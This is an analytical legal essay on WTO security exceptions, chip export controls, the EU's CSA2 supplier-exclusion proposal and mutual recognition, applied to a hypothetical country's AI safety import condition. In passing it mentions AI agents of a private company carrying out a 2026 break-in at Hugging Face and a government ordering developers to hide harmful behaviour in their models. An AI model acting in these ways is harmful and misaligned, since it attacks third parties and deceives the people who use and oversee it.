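The TBT Agreement has no equivalent of GATT's security exception. Its preamble recognises that countries may protect their essential security interests, and Article 2.2 lists national security as a legitimate aim. But Article 2.2 does not contain the words "which it considers", so a panel can decide for itself whether a regulation is necessary. GATT's exception begins "Nothing in this Agreement", which suggests that it excuses only breaches of GATT. No panel appears to have settled whether it can also excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement.

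### *Russia–Traffic in Transit*

For decades governments disagreed about how much the words "which it considers" let a government decide for itself. On the narrowest reading, it decides only whether its action is necessary. On a wider reading, it also decides what its essential security interests are. On the widest, it also decides whether one of the listed circumstances exists, which would leave a panel with nothing to review.

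A WTO panel first had to choose between these readings in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian freight. Relations between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in 2014. From January 2016, Russia required lorries and trains crossing its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan, and later Kyrgyzstan, to enter through Belarus and carry seals and registration cards. It also banned some goods from crossing at all. Ukraine complained that this breached GATT's rules on freedom of transit. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine the restrictions because Russia had declared that they protected its security. It did not defend them under the transit rules.

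In 2019 the panel rejected the widest reading, reasoning that the listed circumstances exist to limit a government's discretion and could not do so if each government decided for itself whether they were met. The drafting history supported this conclusion. In July 1947 an American delegate explained that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun". The delegate said the drafters used the word "emergency" with the period before the United States entered the Second World War in mind, when fighting in Europe had already led it to impose strict trade controls.

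The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they create military interests or interests in maintaining law and public order. A government can rely on this exception only for measures it takes during the emergency.

Governments keep wide discretion over the rest, but they must use it in good faith. A government has to describe its security interest clearly enough to show that it is genuine, and its measure must have some plausible connection to that interest. The government may not relabel a commercial interest as a security interest. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more the government has to explain.

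Russia met these conditions easily. The UN General Assembly had treated the situation as an armed conflict, and other countries had imposed sanctions. The panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency, so a government may be able to rely on one it caused itself. WTO members adopted the panel's report on 26 April 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*.

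### The rulings of 2020 and 2022

In the next dispute, Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was failing to prosecute a company that pirated a Qatari television network's broadcasts on a large scale, and that Saudi Arabia was making it nearly impossible for Qataris to enforce their rights in Saudi courts. Saudi Arabia relied on the security exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which closely follows GATT's. In 2020 the panel found that there was an emergency, because Saudi Arabia and several other countries had cut diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, and Saudi Arabia had accused Qatar of supporting terrorism.

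The emergency did not excuse all of Saudi Arabia's measures, however. The panel accepted that keeping Qataris and their lawyers out of Saudi courts could plausibly protect Saudi security, as part of a policy of ending contact with Qatar. But it found no such link for the refusal to prosecute the pirates, which also harmed rights holders from other countries. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers this review somewhat stricter than the one Russia had faced.

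In December 2022 the United States lost two groups of cases because the panels found no emergency. In one group, China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States argued that worldwide overproduction was weakening industries its security depended on. The panels held that an emergency requires critical or serious international tensions, and that a general concern about supplying the military and critical infrastructure was not enough.

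In the other case, the United States required goods made in Hong Kong to be marked "China" after China tightened its control over the territory in 2020. The panel described an emergency as "a state of affairs, of the utmost gravity" that amounts to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. It accepted that human rights abroad could be a security interest and declined to say that every emergency must involve military interests. But it found that the situation was not grave enough to qualify.

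The 2022 panels required a more serious emergency than the 2019 panel, whose phrase "heightened tension" could describe many ordinary diplomatic disputes. Only the 2019 report has the authority of adoption by WTO members, because Saudi Arabia and the United States appealed the later reports to an Appellate Body that could not hear them. But all the panels agreed that they may review whether an emergency exists.

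### The American objection

The United States maintains that panels may not decide whether a government may rely on the security exceptions. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* it accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", meaning that a court has no legal standard by which to decide it. It pointed to the exception's words "which it considers necessary", and argued that governments have an inherent right to judge their own security and that GATT and WTO members have repeatedly recognised this right. In later cases it argued that a panel should only note that a government has invoked the exception.

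This objection has some merit. A panel of three trade specialists is poorly placed to assess a military threat, especially when the defending government may keep its evidence secret. A government is also unlikely to give up a measure it considers vital just because a panel disagrees.

But these are reasons for panels to defer to governments on whether a measure is necessary, which they already do. Whether two countries are at war, or have broken off relations, is usually a matter of public record. The 2019 panel also reviewed earlier practice and found no common understanding among members about the exception. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, likewise concludes that state practice does not support the claim that Article XXI is entirely self-judging. If the American view were correct, A could exclude B's scanners just by writing "national security"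 in its reply to the complaint, and B could do the same to A's exports.

The United States still maintains that national security is a political matter that WTO dispute settlement cannot resolve. It repeated this position in January 2023 in reply to a Chinese complaint about export controls on chips. No panel appears to have ruled on the security exceptions since then.

### Is unsafe AI an emergency?

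A general fear of foreign models would not meet the standard of any of these rulings. The treaty refers to an emergency "in international relations", so A must point to a crisis between states, which a dangerous technology can fail to cause even when the danger is urgent. If A and B exchange ambassadors and trade normally but disagree about AI regulation, they have the kind of political difference that the 2019 panel excluded. Expert warnings about extinction might show that A has an essential security interest in AI safety, but not that its relations with B are close to collapse.

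Shang and Du took a more generous view in 2021. They argued that sanctions over the misuse of AI would qualify if the situation were serious enough, and gave the unrest in Hong Kong as a likely example. They suggested that a panel look at whether relations had deteriorated enough to concern the international community, whether other countries recognised the situation, how long it had lasted and whether it had led to sanctions. Such evidence is still useful, but their conclusion about AI sanctions now looks too optimistic, because a panel considered the situation in Hong Kong in 2022 and found no emergency.

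An attack would change the analysis if A could attribute it to B's government. Suppose B's intelligence service uses an AI model to shut down A's power grid for a week, causing deaths in hospitals. A expels B's diplomats and imposes sanctions, and its allies publicly accept that B was responsible. A panel would very probably find an emergency. It would not need to decide whether B was legally to blame, but A would need evidence that relations had broken down.

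A would have a much weaker claim if criminals in B carried out the same attack and B's police helped A find them, because the two governments would be cooperating. A might still have a case if B sheltered the attackers and the two countries came close to conflict over it. A could not rely on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as an emergency, because the AI agents that carried it out belonged to a private company and no government had attacked another.

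Even a real emergency would not excuse every restriction. After the attack on the power grid, A could plausibly ban B's models from its energy companies, hospitals and telephone networks. It could probably ban other software from B too, since B's government might order developers to hide something in it. But if A let its electricity companies keep using B's models while banning B's translation apps, a panel might ask what the ban had to do with the attack.

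A's original condition also has a timing problem, because the exception covers action taken during an emergency, but A applies the condition permanently to every country without a certificate. A crisis with B cannot justify excluding a friendly country's developers when that country has no AI law. It would also no longer justify excluding B's developers once relations returned to normal, even if B still had no AI law.

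### Military supply

The exception for military trade does not require a crisis. Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, argue that it is the proper framework for peacetime controls on dual-use products, which have civilian and military uses. No panel has interpreted this exception in detail. According to *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, governments have relied on Article XXI only to justify action in an emergency.

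The first part of the provision covers arms, ammunition and implements of war. A chip designed to guide a missile might qualify. An ordinary AI chip would not, even if an army bought it, but it could come under the second part, which covers trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".

Svetlicinii and Su call this requirement the "purpose test". When the government imposes the restriction, it must have reason to believe that the trade is meant to supply an army, not just that an army could use the product.

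The word "indirectly" broadens the test. In 1947 an Australian delegate asked whether a country could restrict exports of iron ore that would go first to ordinary smelters and later to a foreign army. The American delegate said yes, if the country was satisfied that the ultimate purpose was military supply. But the negotiators resisted an Australian proposal to cover whatever a country considered necessary for its long-term defence plans, because that could include almost anything.

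An early dispute shows how a government might apply the test. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, including a refusal to export ball bearings that it said were for farm machinery. American experts had concluded from the bearings' size, type and precision that they were meant for aircraft or other military uses. Czechoslovakia objected that practically everything could contribute to a country's war potential, and that controls on this basis would damage peaceful industry. GATT members rejected its complaint by 17 votes to 1. They did not explain how much evidence a government needs, so the case has limited value as a precedent.

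AI has made the Czechoslovak objection more relevant. The same chip can train a model that reads medical scans or one that identifies targets in drone footage, and a buyer can change its use after delivery. Examining the chip, as the American experts examined the ball bearings, will not reveal how the buyer intends to use it.

The test can also cover models. If A stops a developer from selling a targeting model to B's army, the restriction clearly concerns military supply. A would rely on GATT or the corresponding words in GATS, depending on whether a panel classified the model as a good or a service. But a model does not fall under the provision merely because someone could use it for cyberattacks. Svetlicinii and Su conclude that AI's cybersecurity risks fall outside it unless a military uses the technology.

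None of this helps A exclude B's scanners, because shipping scanners to A's hospitals does not supply an army. A might argue that the sales earn money for a developer that also works for B's army, but that reasoning would also let A ban B's shirts, since taxes on shirt factories help pay for B's soldiers. The military supply exception is therefore much more useful for export controls than for an import condition.

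### China's complaint about chip controls

China's complaint against the United States (DS615) is the most important test of whether dual-use AI hardware fits the exception. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The rules also covered some foreign-made products that used American technology, and limited the help Americans could give Chinese chipmakers. China requested consultations, the first formal step in a WTO dispute, on 12 December 2022.

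China claims the controls breach the most-favoured-nation duty in GATT Article I, the ban on export restrictions in Article XI and several other obligations. It says the United States controls about 2,800 items, roughly 1,000 more than international agreements cover. It also quotes a policy statement in American law about maintaining leadership in science and technology, as evidence that the United States wants to preserve its technological advantage.

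The United States says that the controls impede China's military modernisation, its weapons programmes and its ability to repress human rights. Restricting chips for the Chinese army is close to the text of the military supply exception, but Svetlicinii and Su point out that restricting them because the police might use them for surveillance is not, unless the military itself commits the abuses.

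Jaffe thinks the United States would struggle to prove an emergency under the 2022 rulings and should rely instead on the exception for military supply. The United States could cite China's policy of "military–civil fusion", which encourages private companies to supply the army, and a 2024 Reuters report that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. Jaffe thinks the security defence is somewhere between likely to succeed and a close call.

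The defence is stronger for some parts of the controls than for others. Refusing a licence to a company on the Military End User List is easier to defend, because the list names buyers linked to foreign armed forces. A presumption against selling advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China is harder to defend, since many of those companies make games, run online shops or sell medical software. The United States would answer that it cannot trace a chip after delivery, and that the Chinese government could direct any of these companies to share its computers with the army.

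The United States' right to keep intelligence secret would make this answer hard to challenge. Svetlicinii and Su warn that a panel might accept proof that a product has a potential military use without requiring proof that the army is getting it. The purpose test could then permit controls on almost any advanced chip. A panel should at least expect the United States to explain from public evidence why buyers of a given type of chip are likely to pass it to the army.

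China could also point out that the United States has negotiated over its controls. In September 2025 the United States extended some restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. It then agreed to suspend this extension for a year in return for China relaxing its own controls on critical minerals. China could argue that a government does not trade away a restriction it needs for its security. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because armies also need those minerals and governments often bargain over weapons.

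China expanded its complaint in September 2023 and again in January 2025, after a new round of American controls. It does not appear to have asked for a panel, although WTO rules allowed this after 60 days of consultations. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the dispute as pending. China may have little to gain from a ruling, since it defends its own export controls and the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

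### Could the UN Security Council authorise a restriction?

Article XXI(c) covers action a country takes to carry out its "obligations" under the UN Charter. It omits the words "which it considers", so a panel could decide for itself whether an obligation existed.

Shang and Du propose a broad reading of this exception, which they note no government had yet relied on before a panel. They argue that sanctions against repressive uses of AI could count as carrying out a Charter duty, because the Charter commits the UN to promoting human rights as a basis for peaceful relations. But a general duty to promote human rights does not oblige A to block a particular import. If it did, governments could use it to justify trade sanctions against any country with a poor human rights record, and the limits in Article XXI(b) would matter much less.

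UN members must carry out binding decisions of the Security Council. If the Council ordered every country to stop buying advanced models from B until B admitted inspectors, A could block those models even if it had no crisis with B. A could not use the decision to exclude B's medical scanners if the Council had not mentioned them. A Council resolution that merely encouraged countries to regulate AI would not create such an obligation, and neither would a General Assembly resolution, which is a recommendation.

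Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires countries to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, partly through export controls. If a model could help design a pathogen and A put it on its export control list, A could argue that the resolution obliged it to restrict exports of that model. The argument would not cover restrictions on imports of ordinary chatbots, or a rule that B must pass a general AI law.

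Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto a new resolution on AI. They include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, so either country could block a ban on its own companies' models.

### Safety laws and adversaries

A measure that depends on a country's safety laws fits the security exceptions less well than one that names an adversary. For example, the export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop a hospital in Norway, a military ally of the United States, from buying American AI hardware if Norway had no comparable laws. A hostile country that passed comparable laws could buy the same hardware for its army.

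The United States could argue that a global race to build dangerous AI threatens its essential security interests, and a panel would probably accept that such an interest exists. But the bill would still have to fit one of the listed circumstances. The United States has no emergency in its relations with Norway, and a hospital is not a military establishment. The bill's demands beyond safety would also make it harder to show a plausible connection with security.

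A government that names an adversary can present evidence about that country's conduct, such as an attack, a threat of war or the diversion of chips to its army, though the Hong Kong ruling shows that naming an adversary is not enough by itself. If B's government attacked A, A could replace its condition with a ban on models from B. The ban would be much more likely to qualify under the security exceptions. Unlike the condition, however, it would give B no reason to pass an AI safety law, because passing one would not end the crisis. The EU's CSA2 proposal, which would exclude suppliers from designated countries, is closer to such a ban than to A's original condition.

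## How do these rules apply to the EU proposal to exclude suppliers from designated countries?

Under CSA2, the EU would assess technology suppliers partly by the laws of their home country, which makes the proposal the closest real counterpart to A's country-based condition. The European Commission proposed it on 20 January 2026 to protect telephone networks and other critical systems from foreign interference. It is not an AI safety law. EU member states have reportedly abandoned its most disputed part, the power to designate whole countries, but the original text still matters because lawyers and the Chinese government have assessed that version against WTO rules.

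### How the EU would designate a country

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) targets "non-technical risks" in the supply of information and communications technology (ICT). These risks arise from the supplier's circumstances, unlike technical risks that an engineer can look for, such as a flaw in a router's software. A foreign government might, for example, order a company to shut down equipment that it has already sold to European customers.

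The Commission could begin with a formal risk assessment or with other information, such as a public statement by a member state. If a country outside the EU then appeared to pose a "serious and structural" risk, the Commission would check whether the country's laws make companies report flaws in software or hardware to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, and whether independent sources show that this happens in practice. It would also check whether the country lacks courts and democratic oversight that could correct such problems. It would consider substantiated information about cyberattacks by groups controlled from the country, together with the country's inability or unwillingness to help deal with them, and relevant findings by the EU, member states or international organisations. The proposal does not fix the weight of these factors or require all of them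 to be present.

The reporting laws matter because a flaw known only to the manufacturer and its government is useful to that government's hackers until the manufacturer repairs it. Even a careful manufacturer cannot avoid this problem, because the law requires it to report flaws.

Once the Commission had designated a country, every ICT supplier based there would count as a "high-risk supplier". So would any supplier elsewhere that was controlled by the country, by a company based there or by one of its nationals. The law firm Freshfields stresses that this status would follow from location or ownership, without an assessment of the individual company. The Commission would hear a supplier before listing it as high-risk, but only about where it is based and who owns and controls it.

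### What exclusion would mean

CSA2 covers 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport, health, finance and manufacturing. The Commission would identify the "key ICT assets" in a supply chain and could then ban companies in these sectors from using high-risk suppliers' components in those assets. The proposal itself imposes this ban on telecommunications networks. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from the publication of the list to remove the banned components, while the Commission would set the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later. An operator that broke the ban could be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

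High-risk suppliers would also lose their European cybersecurity certificates. They could not bid for public contracts to supply key ICT assets, receive EU funding for such work, or help write European cybersecurity standards.

Unlike A's original condition, CSA2 would let an individual supplier request an exemption. The supplier would have to provide clear evidence of measures that ensure "the absence of any possible exercise of undue interference" by the designated country. The Commission would charge a fee, decide within nine months and consider whether an exemption would harm the EU's interests. It could also require regular independent audits. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* predicts that suppliers will find the standard hard to meet. An exemption would lift only the bans on use and on public contracts. The supplier still could not hold a certificate, so it would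 remain excluded wherever EU or national law made certification compulsory.

The proposal would also let the Commission, after a risk assessment, forbid companies in the critical sectors to send data to countries outside the EU or have it processed there remotely. Such an order could cut a hospital in the EU off from an AI model it relied on if the model ran on a server in B, even if the EU had never designated B.

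### Where the proposal stands

Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 advances amid member states concerns over EU competence* (2026) describes early doubts among member states, recorded in a 22 May progress report by the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Governments wanted a clearer method for identifying high-risk suppliers, and several asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had the power to adopt these measures.

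In late November Politico reported that governments had dropped country designation. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine parmi les pays* (2026) relayed the report on 30 November and added that Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei would still face restrictions. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* that governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing. The EU could still ban or remove dangerous equipment, but it would target individual companies rather than whole countries. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised it and suggested that the EU could lose geopolitical influence by not naming its adversaries.

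CSA2 is not yet law, and the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The Parliament could try to restore country designation, but the Council would have to accept it.

### The case that CSA2 breaches WTO law

Van den Bossche's July 2026 article, *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0*, finds that the proposal likely breaches both GATT and GATS. Van den Bossche is a former chair of the Appellate Body and advises the law firm King & Wood.

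The GATT argument rests on Articles I and III:4. CSA2 would affect the sale and use of ICT products inside the EU and would exclude some foreign products from key assets while like products from the EU and other countries remained available. China also relies on Article XI's ban on import restrictions. That claim is weaker here than against A's original condition, because the EU would restrict where its companies may use a router but would not stop the router at the border.

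Van den Bossche thinks a panel could presume that the products are like, since CSA2 distinguishes between them by origin. This may be optimistic after *Argentina–Financial Services*, because designation under CSA2, like the classification in that case, would depend on how a foreign government behaved. China would do better to prove that the products compete. Van den Bossche reports that Chinese companies provided 59% of the radio equipment for Germany's 5G networks in 2022 and 70% of the solar inverters installed in Europe in 2023. Nokia and Ericsson sell similar network equipment, so European operators evidently had a choice.

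Van den Bossche adds that these customers are experts, whose preferences probably depend on technical differences between products. The EU could reply that an operator planning to keep its equipment for years has good reason to care whether a foreign government can interfere with it. But many operators bought Chinese equipment when this worry was already well known, which suggests that the products competed despite it.

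Ownership complicates the GATT claim because GATT protects products based on where they come from, whereas CSA2 would exclude suppliers based on who controls them. If the EU designated B, and a company owned by B's nationals made its routers in C, the EU would exclude goods from C, so C could complain. If the company made the routers inside the EU, they would be domestic products and B would have difficulty relying on GATT. GATS is more useful here because it also protects foreign-owned companies that supply services from within the EU.

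The TBT claim is harder because it is unclear whether a rule about a supplier's ownership lays down a product characteristic or a related production method. The reasoning in *EC–Seal Products* suggests that it does not. If the TBT Agreement does apply, the EU could also argue that its different treatment of suppliers reflects a legitimate regulatory distinction. Van den Bossche reports that the Commission recognises in its impact assessment a duty to notify draft measures under the agreement, but that the EU had not notified CSA2 by 20 July.

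China's position is also weaker on public contracts, because GATT exempts much government purchasing from national treatment. But the exemption does not cover everything in CSA2. For example, a public electricity company that buys inverters to generate power for sale is not buying them only for governmental purposes.

### Companies that the EU could never list

Geraldo Vidigal, a trade lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, reached a similar conclusion in a legal opinion of 8 September 2026, requested by the law firm VVGB Advocaten. According to the Amsterdam Center for International Law's summary (2026), he found that CSA2 would violate most-favoured-nation treatment and national treatment for goods and services, WTO rules on investment measures, the EU's commitments on foreign ownership of service companies, and the newer rules on services licensing.

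Vidigal's main objection is that a company based in the EU, and owned and controlled by EU nationals, could never become a high-risk supplier, whatever it did. Vidigal argues this would distort competition even before the Commission listed anyone. A buyer that wanted to avoid replacing its equipment in three years would choose an EU company, because only EU companies would carry no risk of a later ban.

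This would matter more for some foreign suppliers than for others. A network operator would have an obvious reason to avoid Huawei, but less reason to avoid a company from a country that the EU was unlikely to designate. The objection to the rule itself does not depend on predicting which countries the EU will designate. If careless or compromised suppliers are dangerous, the EU also needs a way to deal with domestic ones, and its other cybersecurity laws address technical flaws more readily than hidden foreign influence.

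Van den Bossche and Vidigal rely on treaty text and published rulings, so others can check their arguments. But Van den Bossche's role at a law firm and the origin of Vidigal's opinion are reasons to consider the EU's possible replies carefully.

### China's objections and the Commission's reasons

On 17 April 2026, China sent the Commission written comments alleging breaches of GATT, GATS and the TBT Agreement, as well as the WTO's rules on subsidies and on confidential business information. Van den Bossche remarks that this list seems to include almost every possible claim, but he suggests several more. At a press conference on 23 April, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the EU discriminated against Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China warns EU of countermeasures over planned Cybersecurity Act revisions* (2026).

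China took its objections to the WTO's Council for Trade in Services in early June. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports that China called the measures disguised industrial protection and accused the EU of breaking its services schedule commitments on data processing, databases, software, and the maintenance and repair of computers. China acknowledged that Malta, Slovakia, Cyprus and Poland had made reservations. It argued that if the EU has committed to letting foreign companies repair computers, it may not bar high-risk suppliers from that work in the supply chains of critical sectors. China also said that the Commission would not administer its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, as GATS Article VI requires.

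Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, says that China asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions on countries of concern, non-technical risks and high-risk suppliers. The meeting also covered concerns that other members had raised about China's own cybersecurity rules.

In the impact assessment accompanying the proposal, which Van den Bossche quotes, the Commission called the measures "a necessary and proportionate intervention" and said they were compatible with the EU's WTO commitments. It accepted that they could restrict trade but thought the aim of securing critical supply chains would justify this. To explain this aim, the Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* says that a secure supply chain depends on the supplier as well as the technical quality of the product,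 because reliance on a supplier may give a foreign government influence.

Van den Bossche objects that the Commission asserts WTO consistency in its impact assessment without any analysis, and does not mention the WTO in the draft law or its explanatory memorandum. This is a fair criticism of the Commission's preparation, but it does not settle whether CSA2 is lawful. After the clean energy ruling of January 2026, the EU would be safer if it put its reasoning on record before any dispute began, though its documents consistently describe a security aim.

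### How the EU could defend CSA2

The EU's best argument is that excluding these suppliers is necessary. China would probably propose that the EU instead test every supplier's equipment for flaws. But a router that passes every test today may receive a harmful software update next year, perhaps because a government ordered the manufacturer to send it. The EU could cite the asbestos ruling to argue that testing would leave part of the risk in place.

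China has a good answer in CSA2 itself, which lists milder measures than bans that the Commission could impose on companies in critical sectors. It could require them to disable remote access to key assets, divide their networks into separate parts, have outsiders test their hardware and software, use vetted staff or buy from several suppliers. These measures address foreign interference directly, and the exemption procedure is based on the premise that a supplier's precautions can sometimes be enough. The EU would have to explain why these measures were inadequate for the particular equipment it had banned. Its case would be stronger for the core of a mobile network than for a device that works without an internet connection.

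The public order exception for services plausibly covers the security of telephone networks and power grids, since the panel in *EU–Energy Package* accepted that a secure gas supply is a matter of public order. Van den Bossche's doubt that any of the general exceptions fits cybersecurity well therefore seems too pessimistic for services. For goods, the EU would need a different exception. It could rely on the one for protecting life and health where an attack might shut down hospitals or electricity, but this would be a less natural defence for much of the equipment that CSA2 covers.

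The chapeau would be the most serious obstacle. Vidigal's objection closely resembles the reason the EU lost on this point in the gas case, where three member states vetted only foreign-controlled operators for threats to supply. An EU-owned company can also be open to foreign influence, for example if an employee secretly works for a foreign intelligence service.

Van den Bossche adds that a panel might examine whether the EU had applied CSA2 too rigidly and whether it had first tried to negotiate. The exemption for individual suppliers would help the EU on the first point if companies could obtain it in practice. The proposal does not require talks with a country before designation, and the designation procedure does not give that country a hearing. China has offered discussions on cybersecurity. If the EU designated China without accepting that offer, China could compare its treatment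 with how the United States treated the Asian shrimp exporters before 1998.

The security exceptions would not obviously justify CSA2 either. A persistent threat of cyberattacks is not by itself an "emergency in international relations" as panels have understood the phrase, and the EU could designate a country partly because of laws that country maintains in peacetime.

If CSA2 became law in its original form and China brought a complaint, the dispute could reach a binding outcome, because the EU and China both belong to the MPIA.

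### Would a list of companies be safer?

The member states' reported change would remove the most obvious form of discrimination. The Commission would have to explain what made a particular company dangerous, and could no longer exclude a supplier merely because of its nationality.

The original proposal already contains a power of this kind, which could still allow discrimination. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission could ban components from a specific company that posed a significant risk to at least three member states, even if the EU had not designated its home country. But the company must be based outside the EU or have owners from outside it. If the final law keeps that limit, Vidigal's objection will still apply, because no wholly EU-owned company could be listed.

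Even if the power to exclude suppliers also covered EU companies, it could discriminate in practice. If the Commission listed only Chinese companies, China would compare the list with the exception in the EU's ban on seal products, which was neutral only on paper. The EU could answer with the evidence against each company and proof that it had investigated others under the same criteria.

### What an AI safety condition could learn from CSA2

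A's original condition shares CSA2's central weakness, since both make a company's market access depend on its country. It is harsher than CSA2 in that the developer in B cannot ask for an exemption. A could avoid both problems by applying its safety requirements to its own developers and letting any foreign developer prove that it meets them. A should make this route easier to use than CSA2's exemption process. A developer can show inspectors how it trained and tested a model, but it may be impossible to prove that no government could ever interfere with a company.

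If A judges countries rather than individual suppliers, its case is weaker than the EU's. CSA2 is partly a response to laws that compel suppliers to act in certain ways. If B requires companies to report undisclosed software flaws to the government, even careful companies are exposed, so B's law is useful evidence about each supplier. The absence of an AI safety law does not provide the same evidence, because it does not force any supplier to train a model carelessly.

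CSA2 is also narrower than A's condition. It would keep high-risk suppliers' components out of key assets in critical sectors, but a household could still buy a router from one of those suppliers. A would exclude every model from B, even one that only suggests recipes. If A limited its condition to power stations, hospitals and similar uses, it would restrict less trade and could more easily show that its measure was necessary.

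The EU could also cite past cyberattacks if it had evidence that a foreign government controlled the attackers. A has no comparable evidence against B, whose only failing is not having passed a law.

For goods, A has one advantage over the EU. The exception for life and health fits A's aim better than it fits the EU's aim of securing telephone networks, because a scanner that misses tumours harms patients directly.

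The EU's reasoning would be most useful to A if B's government could order developers to hide harmful behaviour in their models. A developer might be unable to refuse, and testing might not reveal the behaviour. A could then justify closer scrutiny of B's models in hospitals and power stations, with an exemption for developers that let independent inspectors watch the training and control later updates. The reason for this scrutiny would be the government's power over developers, not B's lack of an AI safety law, and passing such a law would not remove the danger if the government kept that power.

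## Can countries with similar AI rules lawfully give one another better access?

Instead of deciding alone whose AI to admit, Country A could agree with Country C, which has a similar AI law, that each will admit the other's AI with few checks. If Country B's products do not get the same access, the agreement conflicts with most-favoured-nation treatment, and A and C need a rule that excuses it. Regional trade agreements and mutual recognition can make trade between A and C easier, but only a waiver from the other WTO members can authorise them to exclude B's products.

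### Regional trade agreements

GATT Article XXIV lets members form free trade areas, in which they remove barriers to one another's goods, and customs unions, in which they also set common tariffs on goods from outside. Both must free "substantially all the trade" between their members. In *Turkey–Textiles* (1999), the Appellate Body said that this means less than all trade but considerably more than some of it. Members have never agreed on a percentage, but a pact between A and C that covered only scanners and AI chips would fall far short. Without this requirement, governments could favour chosen partners one product at a time, which would undo most of the protection that most-favoured-nation treatment provides.

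GATS Article V sets a similar test for services. An agreement must have "substantial sectoral coverage", which depends on the number of sectors, the volume of trade and the modes of supply, so a pact on data processing alone would fail. The parties must also remove substantially all discrimination against one another's suppliers in the sectors the agreement covers.

If A and C already have a broad trade agreement, they could add a chapter on AI. That could excuse some of the advantages they give each other, but not a new ban on B. Under GATT Article XXIV:5, the rules that A applies to outsiders may not become more restrictive overall when it forms a free trade area or customs union. GATS Article V:4 similarly forbids the parties to raise the overall level of barriers against outsiders in the sectors the agreement covers.

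When Turkey formed a customs union with the European Communities in the 1990s, it adopted quotas like theirs on Indian textiles and defended them under Article XXIV. It argued that without the quotas, the Communities would have excluded Turkish textiles from the arrangement to keep Indian products from entering through Turkey. The Appellate Body held that Turkey could rely on Article XXIV only if it could not have formed the union without the quotas. The defence failed because certificates of origin would have let the Communities tell Turkish textiles from Indian ones.

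C might have the same worry about B's scanners arriving through A. Under the reasoning in *Turkey–Textiles*, C could check where the scanners came from at its own border, and A would not have to ban them. Checking is harder for downloaded weights, which do not pass through customs.

For services, B's developer might benefit from the pact by setting up a company in C. Under GATS Article V:6, a company set up under C's law and doing substantial business there can generally claim the treatment that A promises to C's suppliers, even if its owners are in B. (Agreements among developing countries only may be stricter.) Extending this treatment to the company is reasonable if C's regulator supervises it. A's obligations are less clear for a model that the developer trained in B before the move.

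Governments rarely test whether these agreements meet the conditions. The WTO's *Members review regional trade agreements, confirm meeting frequency, adopt annual report* (2026) describes a meeting on 29 October at which a committee considered five agreements among members and three involving non-members. Such reviews make agreements more transparent but do not settle whether they are lawful. An agreement that may be unlawful can therefore last for years unless another government brings a dispute.

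### Recognising each other's tests and licences

A and C can trust each other's regulators without a broad trade agreement. For goods, they can treat each other's rules as equivalent under Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement, or just accept each other's test results. Accepting test results requires less trust, since a laboratory in C would still check scanners against A's rules.

Article 6.3 of the TBT Agreement encourages governments to negotiate the mutual recognition of test results when another member asks. It does not oblige them to reach an agreement or say that an agreement between A and C must be open to B. But the TBT Agreement and GATT still require equal treatment. If A accepts reports from C's laboratories on any scanner, B's developer can send its scanner to C for testing. If A accepts them only for scanners made in C, identical scanners with identical reports from the same laboratory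 get different treatment, and B has a good claim.

GATS Article VII is more explicit about what A must offer members outside the arrangement. If A recognises C's licences under an agreement, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to join or to negotiate a comparable one. If A recognises them on its own initiative, it must let any other member show that licences or certificates obtained in its territory, or "requirements met" there, should be recognised. A must also tell the WTO as early as possible that it is opening negotiations, so that other members can say whether they want to take part.

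The phrase "requirements met" could help B. B has no AI licence for A to recognise, but its government could show that the careful developer has already passed an equivalent audit in B. The developer could not make this case itself, because Article VII gives that opportunity to governments. A could still refuse recognition if the audit was less thorough than C's, because B is entitled only to a chance to make its case.

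Recognition works best when A runs an ordinary licensing process open to developers everywhere and lets C's developers skip the steps that C's regulator has already carried out. B's developer would face a slower and more expensive process, but it could still get a licence. If A had no ordinary process and admitted only models approved by recognised regulators, recognition would in effect be a country-based condition, despite Article VII's ban on discriminatory recognition. Trager and colleagues' proposed certification body would face the same difficulty if certified countries admitted no developers from uncertified ones.

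### The Kimberley waiver

WTO members once authorised a condition very close to A's original one. In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for their wars. Governments and the diamond industry responded with the Kimberley Process, which requires every batch of exported rough diamonds to have a government certificate that it does not finance rebels. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, so an honest miner in such a country is in the same position as the careful developer in B.

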